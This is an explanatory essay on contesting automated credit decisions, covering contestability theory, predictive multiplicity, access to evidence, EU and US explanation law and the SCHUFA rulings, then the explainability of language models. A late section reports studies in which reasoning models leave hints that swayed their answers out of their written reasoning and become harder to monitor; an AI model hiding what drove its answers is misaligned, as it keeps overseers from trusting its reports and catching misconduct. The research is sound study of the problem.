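normatively correct: approve if she would repay the loan

epistemically correct: approve if p(x) > τ

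actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x is her true record, p(x) is the probability that someone with that record repays, and τ is the lender's cut-off. The lender has only a stored version of the record, x̃, which may contain mistakes, and a model p̂ that estimates p.

Suppose a lender's cut-off for approval is an 80% chance of repaying. The model gives an applicant a 76% chance, so the lender refuses her. But 85% of people with her true record repay, so the epistemically correct decision is to approve her. If she is one of the 15% who would default, for example because she will lose her job next year, the normatively correct decision is still to refuse her.

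All three definitions take the lender's own aims and cut-off for granted. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside ethical objections, such as that the cut-off is too strict or that the model discriminates. This gives the applicant a practical advantage in negotiation, because she only has to hold the lender to its own standards.

They then rank challenges from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
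|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true record warrants | Wrong feature values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for her or for some record close to hers | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
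| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for her or for some record close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The lower two levels don't justify reversing a refusal, since nearly every model makes errors somewhere.

### An odd explanation is not proof

An explanation can suggest that a model made a mistake without showing that the decision itself was wrong. In a dataset of German loan applications, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom a decision tree refused for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Asking for more money shouldn't help an applicant, so the model has probably made a mistake, but the mistake could be either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

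The researchers chose this applicant because her counterfactual was the closest of any refused applicant's. The tree was also less accurate, at 68%, than approving everyone would have been, at about 70%. A better model might produce fewer such oddities, but it would be just as hard to tell from the explanation which of the two decisions was wrong.

Their proof that the problem is general uses a model simple enough to check by hand. In loan terms, suppose each applicant has a savings index s between 0 and 1, and the probability of repaying is exactly s. The lender wants to approve people whose probability is above 50%. Its model instead estimates the probability as 2s when s is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2s otherwise, so it approves people between about 0.25 and 0.75. Each row of the table combines an accurate explanation with a sound intuition:

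| Person | Explanation | Intuition | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.20, refused | Counterfactual: approved at 0.26 | People this similar should get the same decision | The approval at 0.26 |
| s = 0.60, approved | LIME: more savings lower the estimate | More savings should not make repayment less likely | The estimates, such as 90% instead of 55% at s = 0.55 |
| s = 0.55, approved | Anchor: the model approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.74 | Savings below 0.5 are reason enough to refuse | Approvals below 0.5, such as at 0.49 |

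Every conflict reveals a real error, but the decision about the person is correct in all three rows. In the second row, everyone within 0.1 of the person also gets a correct decision. But the model wrongly refuses someone at s = 0.80, who would get exactly the same LIME coefficient as the person at 0.60. The same explanation can therefore accompany either a right or a wrong decision.

The intuitions may be wrong. The rule that similar people should get the same decision can't hold for everyone, because any cut-off separates some people with almost identical records. Freiesleben and colleagues mention applicants aged 17 and 18, of whom only the older can legally sign a loan contract.

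### Evidence from equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give the same person different outputs. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this happens because models can make the same number of errors but about different people. If two models are each wrong about ten of the same hundred applicants, and they are never wrong about the same applicant, they disagree about twenty. Which model a lender uses may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used in training.

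Suppose the lender trains its model 100 times, changing only such choices, and 60 of the models refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. Either way,

probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

which is 40% here. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it used, it can't claim to be confident in the refusal.

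To give her this evidence, the lender would have to tell her how many of the comparable models would have approved her. It would also have to draw those models at random from all the models that performed well enough, without looking at her data. Otherwise, it could pick models that agreed with its decision. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that producing many models by simple retraining is feasible and works with any type of model. They want developers to tell the organisation using the system how much the models disagree about each person, so that it can have a human review the doubtful cases.

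Disagreement among models doesn't show that a decision was wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. A vote of 60 to 40 for refusal may only mean that the applicant is near the cut-off. Even a unanimous refusal could be wrong, since all the models may have learned from the same flawed data.

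Models may also disagree less often in practice than they could in theory. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed about individuals much more often than the worst case would suggest. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. This gives the individual the benefit of the doubt, but a lender that did the same would also approve more people who go on to default.

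### Wrong records and missing facts

An incorrect feature value is easier to act on. Suppose the missed payment in the loan applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. Once the record is corrected, her score is 9 and the model approves her. The lender should therefore have approved her, and it can dispute this only by questioning its own model.

To find such an error, she needs to see all the information the lender used about her, including data from other sources. To show that the error mattered, she also needs to be able to run the model on the corrected record. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that lenders let applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs.

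A record can also be accurate but leave out something important. The applicant may have missed a payment only because her bank's computers failed that day, or she may have just signed a contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if they would change the decision. The lender would have to let her submit this evidence and take it into account. It would also help her to know which features the model uses, since otherwise she can't tell which relevant facts it leaves out.

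Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that, if models are as good as possible, additional features never increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, the theorem holds only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose the cut-off is 80% and 85% of a group repay. The lender approves the whole group and makes the wrong decision for 15% of them. If new evidence divides the group into equal halves that repay 95% and 75% of the time, the lender refuses the second half and now makes the wrong decision for 40% of the group. Refusing them can still be the better policy. A cut-off of 80% makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, and at those costs the new evidence reduces the average cost of errors.

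In practice, the lender has no model that can turn a letter from the applicant's bank into a probability, so someone has to judge how much it matters. The applicant will submit only evidence in her favour, and the lender has to allow for that. Her evidence deserves the most weight when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about her.

Meeting all these requirements would be expensive and might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all. They add that European data protection law arguably already gives people rights to this evidence.

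### What a challenge needs besides an explanation

Having the right evidence doesn't help if nobody has to consider it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A lender gives no reason for a refusal | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | The reason is "insufficient credit history", and the applicant can't check it | Access to evidence |
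| Evidence without a forum | A website says when it removed a post but offers no appeal | A right of appeal |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published standards |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct it | Mandatory correction |

Better explanation methods address only the first failure. To find out how much the second matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, the people affected succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had full or partial access to evidence, and in 1 of 11 when they had none.

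The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, 34 of the 36 who had a detailed explanation succeeded, as did 33 of the 35 who had none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

These figures don't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers may take only cases they can prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. The coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the people affected could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do. A single researcher did all the coding, and some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. For example, it reports 11 resolved cases without access in one place and 13 in another. The comparison gives reason to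 doubt that better explanations alone would help many people win, but it can't show how much access to evidence would help.

Stewart proposes that people should be able to submit altered versions of their own application and see how the result changes. In an invented example, a hiring system gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Stewart would limit the tests to about 50 so that people can't reconstruct the model.

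Maria's result is a counterfactual that she chose herself. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also recommend letting the person choose, because companies have an interest in picking counterfactuals that reveal nothing awkward, as the bank did when it didn't mention an applicant's sex. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to query the model too. All three papers reject the usual practice, in which the organisation gives the person a single explanation of its own choosing.

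They differ over what Maria's result would prove. Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions, it might show that at least one of the two scores is wrong, but not that 0.42 is. For Huang and Grote, the result could be enough for her to demand a review even if 0.42 were the more accurate prediction, because an employer may have no right to use her age. Stewart takes a middle position, in which the difference between the scores gives Maria grounds for an appeal, but the employer can defeat it with a legitimate reason.

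Finding the right question can be hard. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rejects a woman who isn't white. It would still reject her if she were a white woman or a man who isn't white, but not if she were a white man. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 combinations, and 50 tests wouldn't cover even the 55 that change only one or two characteristics. Huang and Grote suggest having case workers who know the law and the system help people choose their questions, though this would make challenges more expensive.

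### Explanations as a first step

Huang and Grote ask only for enough information to start a review, which can be less than is needed to reverse a decision. By this standard, explanations are much more useful than Freiesleben and colleagues' theorems may suggest. The German applicant could not prove that her refusal was the mistake, but if it and the approval of a slightly larger loan can't both be right, there is a serious chance that the refusal is wrong, and someone should look at her file. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept that errors close to a person's record can be a starting point for a challenge.

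An explanation can also establish a fact that a lawsuit needs. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose lawsuit concerned an algorithm that used personality tests to screen applicants for service jobs. If a better test result would not have got him an interview, he could hardly have blamed the test. If it would have, he would still have had to show that his illness had lowered his score and was irrelevant to the work. A counterfactual could establish that the test had made the difference, which his case required, but not these further points.

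Whether an explanation leads someone to challenge a decision depends on which fact it draws attention to. If the missed payment in the loan applicant's file belongs to someone else, the counterfactual "without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" would alert her to the error, but an equally true counterfactual about her debt would not. SHAP could even draw her attention away from the error. Her missed payment has a negative SHAP value relative to the population of past applicants, meaning it helped her application, so a letter listing only the reasons against her would leave it out. If the lender sent her the record it had used, she could spot the mistake without any explanation of her score.

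## What does the law say an explanation must cover?

In the European Union, the applicant can ask for that record. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Rights to an explanation are narrower, and they differ in what they cover:

| Rule | Who must explain | What they must explain |
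|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes an automated decision, sometimes a credit bureau | The logic of the decision, its significance and its expected consequences |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The credit assessment, including the logic of the automated part and its effect on the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the AI system | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
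| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A lender that used a credit score | The main factors that lowered the score |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The specific reasons for the refusal |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision relies on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

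Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and envisaged consequences. A right to an explanation of the particular decision appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, so courts have had to work out what "logic" includes.

Both articles apply if the lender's software refuses the applicant and nobody looks at her file, but they generally don't if a loan officer weighs the score against other facts before refusing her.

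Unusually, the reference to consequences covers the effect on the person. SHAP values can't show this effect, because the model has no information about what happens to people after a refusal. A bureau could meet the requirement in plain words, for example by warning that a poor score may prevent someone from getting a phone contract or a flat.

### When a score is itself a decision

The GDPR's wording left a gap where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, has data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) describes how banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision.

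In case C-634/21, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the credit bureau SCHUFA, which then declined to disclose how it weighted the data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since the bureau would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated it.

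The score is technically still a model output, but the ruling makes it a decision in law, so the bureau has to explain it. The lender's cut-off and business rules may remain unexplained. The applicant could learn from the bureau why her score was 12 without learning that the lender refuses everyone who scores 10 or more.

The court also left national judges to decide, case by case, whether a score had played the determining role. German courts disagreed, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* recounts. One regional court presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them (LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025)). Other courts asked claimants for proof, which only the bank was likely to have.

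### The procedure and principles applied

The Court of Justice addressed the required content of an explanation on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet for her score, it showed her one that indicated excellent credit, according to the SAFE Finance Blog. She then asked about the score the operator must have received, but the bureau refused to give details, citing trade secrets.

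The court held that the bureau must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step is enough. Its purpose is to let the person check and contest the decision.

The judgment adds that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, much like those Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

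The loan applicant's SHAP values would probably not be enough on their own, because they don't describe a procedure or show how a change in her record would affect the result. They could form part of an adequate answer if the bureau also described the comparison group and explained what would have changed the result.

An IT expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted more than this. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, the expert's list included the personal data behind each feature and exact information about how the model turns features into a score. The second item is a global explanation. The Court of Justice did not require as much, and its standard of intelligibility allows a bureau to disclose less than an expert would need to check the model.

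### The four SCHUFA judgments

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied these rulings on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). The claimants had received letters in 2023 that listed their stored data and the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous twelve months. For each score, the letters also listed risk ratings for types of data, such as past payment problems or the length of the credit history. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the results (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

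In the leading case, enquiries from the same bank had produced repayment probabilities ranging from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain the difference. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how the Higher Regional Court of Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influenced the score and to explain how meaningful the score was.

SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the BGH set aside the Dresden judgments as far as they went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing. The BGH agreed that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA makes it automatically. But it held that a score affects someone significantly only if a third party relies on it decisively when dealing with a contract, whereas the Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the claimants. The BGH also found two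 of the claimants' requests too vague, one for the criteria with the "strongest" influence and one for the score's "meaningfulness".

The claimants nevertheless gained a good deal. They only have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an adverse decision about a contract came soon afterward. Courts must then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. Six higher regional courts had required claimants to show more. The BGH also rejected the objection that banks have a legal duty to assess borrowers themselves, pointing out that such a duty doesn't determine how much weight a bank gives to the score in practice. The current wording of that duty, in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's law gazette, allows a bank to lend only if its assessment shows that repayment is likely.

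The 2023 letters, which rated each type of data from "++" to "−−", were inadequate if a score was decisive. According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA would then have to explain the criteria behind those ratings, how it weights the types of data against each other, and anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores.

These ratings resemble a coarse feature attribution, since each one shows whether a type of data counted for or against the person. A list of SHAP values would add some information about weight by replacing the symbols with numbers. But it would still omit the criteria that led to each value, so it would probably be insufficient too.

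It would also leave the differing scores unexplained. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA calculates probabilities for specific purposes. Enquiries from one bank may therefore have involved different models, and a separate list of SHAP values for each score doesn't show why the models produced different results.

The BGH also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which was 20.22% for the claimant in the leading case. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only to inform the person and never sends it to companies. If so, no company can have relied on it, and the person has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to an explanation of it. The Dresden court has to establish whether SCHUFA's claim is true.

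Hubrig objects that the judgments turn a right to control one's data into a tool for limiting damage after a loan or flat has already been lost. This criticism is fair when applied to the logic of the score. But people can request their stored data before any refusal, so someone with another person's missed payment on file could find the error in advance, though she couldn't find out how much it matters.

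Under the judgments, the GDPR also gives people no right, after a refusal, to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. An explanation can therefore be legally complete without any evidence that the score predicts defaults. Pfitzer presents a new section on scoring in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, as going beyond the GDPR's right.

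SCHUFA has been replacing its old scores with one that uses twelve factors, including the number of current accounts and the age of the oldest credit card. PwC Legal lists explainability among the new score's design principles. With so few factors, a bureau could publish the points for every possible value. This would show the criteria and weights more directly than any post hoc method.

### Trade secrets

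In an earlier case, SCHUFA kept its calculation method from a person who had been denied a car loan. The BGH accepted that the method deserved protection as a trade secret, according to *German Supreme Court credit scoring methods can be protected as trade secrets*, published by BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling changed how courts have to treat claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access in advance. In the 2026 judgments, the BGH likewise rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

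The companies have some reason for concern. With the loan formula and the population of past applicants, the SHAP value for debt is −6, −5, −2, 3 or 10, depending on the debt level. The value for missed payments is −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 or 4.5. Five applicants who between them had every debt level and every number of missed payments could pool their letters and learn all nine values. They could then calculate any possible applicant's score, without seeing the formula, by adding that applicant's two values to the average score of 10.5.

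This works because the formula has only two features, which each take few values and don't interact. It would be much harder with a complex model. The models that are easiest to explain are therefore the easiest to copy, which gives companies a commercial reason to prefer opaque ones.

### Whose decision was it?

An applicant can't use these rights unless she knows whom to ask. In Italy, an employee of the postal company Poste Italiane applied through a portal for a loan that Poste offered and Deutsche Bank would provide. The bank refused, and she complained that it had entered her income and existing debts into a shared platform, where Poste staff could see them.

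On 7 October 2026 the Italian data protection authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000, according to Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026). Each company had treated the other as a processor working on its behalf. The authority found that each was independently responsible for the applicant's data, so each company's privacy notice should have named the other as a recipient.

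The decisions concern these notices. The authority did not find that software had made the credit decision, and it did not assess the reasons the applicant received. The notices matter because, by the bank's own account, applicants receive only the final outcome, through Poste, and don't see the credit analysis. An applicant who asked Poste to explain a refusal would therefore be asking a company that did not make the decision.

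The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers the right to ask the lender for a clear explanation when a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give her own view and request a review. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so these rights can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. SHAP values would cover part of the logic at most. The lender would also have to explain how it used the model's score.

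Article 86 of the AI Act applies the same idea beyond lending. When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, people who believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights are entitled to an explanation. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's Annex III lists the systems covered, which include many used for hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

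A list of SHAP values would not satisfy this rule, because it contains neither. A better answer for the loan applicant would be: "Our software gave you a score of 12. We refuse everyone who scores 10 or more, and no employee reviewed your case. The score depended on your debt and one missed payment." For a larger model, SHAP could help write the last sentence. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little to the directive and the GDPR in credit cases.

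Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, but that date may have changed. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission's proposal would have delayed three sections of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final amendment has the same scope, Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026.

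But one of the postponed sections sets out which systems on the list count as high-risk. An organisation could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system and so nothing to explain. Another postponed section contains the duty to tell people that such a system was involved in a decision about them. Even if the right to an explanation already exists, many people may not know they have a reason to use it.

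### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law distinguishes between explaining a score and explaining a decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must also give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements that act, states that disclosing the key factors behind the score does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the decision.

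The regulation also says that a lender may not write only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. If one fact leads to automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact. This requirement therefore covers business rules that an explanation of the score would miss. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give a reason as brief as "length of residence".

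For lenders that use scoring, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, though it doesn't require either. Both look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with a group, either all applicants or those who only just passed. Under the loan formula, applicants who only just passed have a score of 9, with either three missed payments and no debt or a debt level of 3 and no missed payments.

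| Comparison group | Applicant's missed payment (3 points) | Applicant's debt (9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.5 points better than average | 3 points worse |
| Applicants who only just passed | 1.5 points better than average | 4.5 points worse |

The first row contains her SHAP values for the population, with words in place of the signs. When a score is a sum of separate effects, as this one is, the commentary's methods and SHAP with the matching baseline give the same result. A lender that turned the SHAP values into a list of reasons would therefore have a good argument that it had followed the regulation.

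Both methods give debt as the only reason, although she would have got the loan if she had not missed the payment. The commentary also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. A fact that made the difference between refusal and approval seems to be a principal reason in the ordinary sense, but the commentary's own methods would omit it. SHAP can satisfy the American rule in this case partly because the rule lets lenders explain a decision by comparing the applicant with a group.

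The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't excuse vague reasons by saying their algorithm is too complex to understand. It also warned that post hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one.

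Circulars only interpret the law, and new leadership can abandon them. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. It can't use such a notice to abolish the duty to give specific reasons, because Congress put it in the statute. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed rewriting parts of Regulation B, but not the section on reasons for refusal.

That proposal would instead end liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An April 2025 executive order had already directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Weakening this liability removes a group protection that explanations of individual refusals can't replace.

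### When the explainer has something to hide

All these rules rely on the organisation to explain its own system, often to someone who may use the explanation against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc methods are unsuitable for such adversarial contexts. In a disputed loan refusal, for example, the lender wants an explanation that nobody can contest, whereas in a cooperative context, such as developers debugging their own model, everyone wants the most useful explanation.

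They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so any explanation depends on choices made by the lender. The lender chooses the explanation method and its settings, the model itself and, for methods like SHAP, the comparison group. A lender that wants to avoid discussing the applicant's missed payment can do so without lying. If it compares her with the population of past applicants, the missed payment gets a negative SHAP value, and the number it reports is correct.

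Bordt and colleagues use standard datasets to show how much freedom a company has in choosing explanations. A common type of opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each German loan applicant. In an experiment on a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a case where they agreed. A company could therefore change its explanations by switching to an equally accurate model, and an outsider would struggle to show that the choice was improper.

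They also argue that checking the explanations is pointless. To check them, an examiner must be able to run the model on chosen inputs. But an examiner who can do that can test the model directly for discrimination or other faults, without relying on the company's explanations.

This second argument is convincing for regulators but less so for individuals. A refused applicant usually can't run the model and may need some clue to persuade a court or an authority to examine it. Huang and Grote's view that an explanation can justify a review without proving an error is a partial reply to Bordt and colleagues. Even a counterfactual that the lender selected for its own benefit may be true and may reveal a mistake in the applicant's file.

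The law could also take some of these choices away from the lender. A regulator could prescribe the comparison group, or let the applicant choose which facts to change, as Huang and Grote and Stewart propose. Either would stop the lender from picking the most convenient baseline or counterfactual. But the lender would still choose the model, and the diabetes example suggests that this leaves it considerable discretion.

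The two sides' interests also sometimes align. A lender earns money from customers who repay, so it has a reason to give applicants accurate advice about how to qualify next time. If its model treats women worse than men, it has much less reason to reveal that. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for contestation than for recourse.

When they wrote, the AI Act was still a draft without Article 86, and the Court of Justice had not ruled on credit scores. The later law still leaves most of the explaining to the company, but its treatment of trade secrets could allow the direct testing they recommend. If a bureau has to hand its method to a court or an authority, an expert there could run the applicant's record with and without the missed payment instead of relying on the bureau's account of what made the difference.

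## Are explanations of language models and agents limited in the same way?

An expert can rerun a credit score without the missed payment and compare the two numbers. If the lender instead has a language model read the applicant's file and write the letter, the output is a few hundred words long and may differ between runs, even on the same file.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text y after a prompt x is therefore

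p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model predicts each token separately, so explaining a letter of 200 tokens would take 200 local explanations. Even if each token had a probability of 99%, the chance of getting exactly this letter would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The applicant wants to know why the model wrote a refusal, which it could have worded in many other ways.

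Explaining the words that state the refusal can fail to show what led to it. Suppose the letter opens with "Unfortunately" 90% of the time if the file includes her missed payment and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After "Unfortunately, we", the next word is "cannot" 99% of the time in both cases. An explanation of "cannot" that holds the earlier words fixed would give the missed payment no influence, even though it raises the chance of a refusal from 20% to 90%. Chance also played a part, since one in ten applicants with the same file would have received a friendlier letter.

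### Which words in the prompt mattered?

Attribution to the words of a prompt follows the same idea as attribution to the columns of a table. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, define the influence of input token i on output token y as

αᵢ = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x without token i)

where ℓ_y is the raw score that the model converts into a probability for y. As with SHAP, something has to stand in for the missing token, and common choices, such as a vector of zeros or a random token, may be unlike anything the model processed in training. Gradients need no replacement, but nobody can make the tiny change to a word that they assume.

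Removing a word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "not" is removed from "she did not miss a payment". If a file mentions the missed payment twice, removing either mention alone may not change the model's output. Someone who suspects that a particular detail affected the output can still delete every mention of it and run the model several times, which tests this more directly than a coloured map of all the words.

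### The model's written reasoning

Language models can also write their own explanations. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an account of how the model reached the answer. It affects the answer, because the model takes it as input for every later token, but other things may affect the answer too.

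In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' explanations were faithful. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

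Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had earlier reported a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

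Whether readers find an acknowledgement also depends on which part of the output they read. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and took this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. The gap may instead arise because a short answer omits much of a long chain of reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will miss many of the acknowledgements.

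Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. For example, it may answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A.

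A hint test checks for one cause that the experimenter already knows. A model that mentions the hint may still omit other influences, so even mentioning it 100% of the time would not show that the model's reasoning is complete. Someone watching for misconduct doesn't need complete reasoning, though, because a plan to cheat is reason enough to intervene. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues arguing that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring despite being unfaithful.

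Reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less useful. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tracing the computation for one prompt

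Attribution graphs avoid relying on the model's own account by tracing its internal computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. A language model has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each position. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the blocks, made of units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable subject, such as Texas. (They call these units features, a word that elsewhere means a model's inputs.)

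To explain one token, they run the prompt, add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, and keep the attention pattern fixed. The result has exactly the same output as the original model, but only for this prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Each unit's input is now a simple sum, in which unit s contributes to unit t

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

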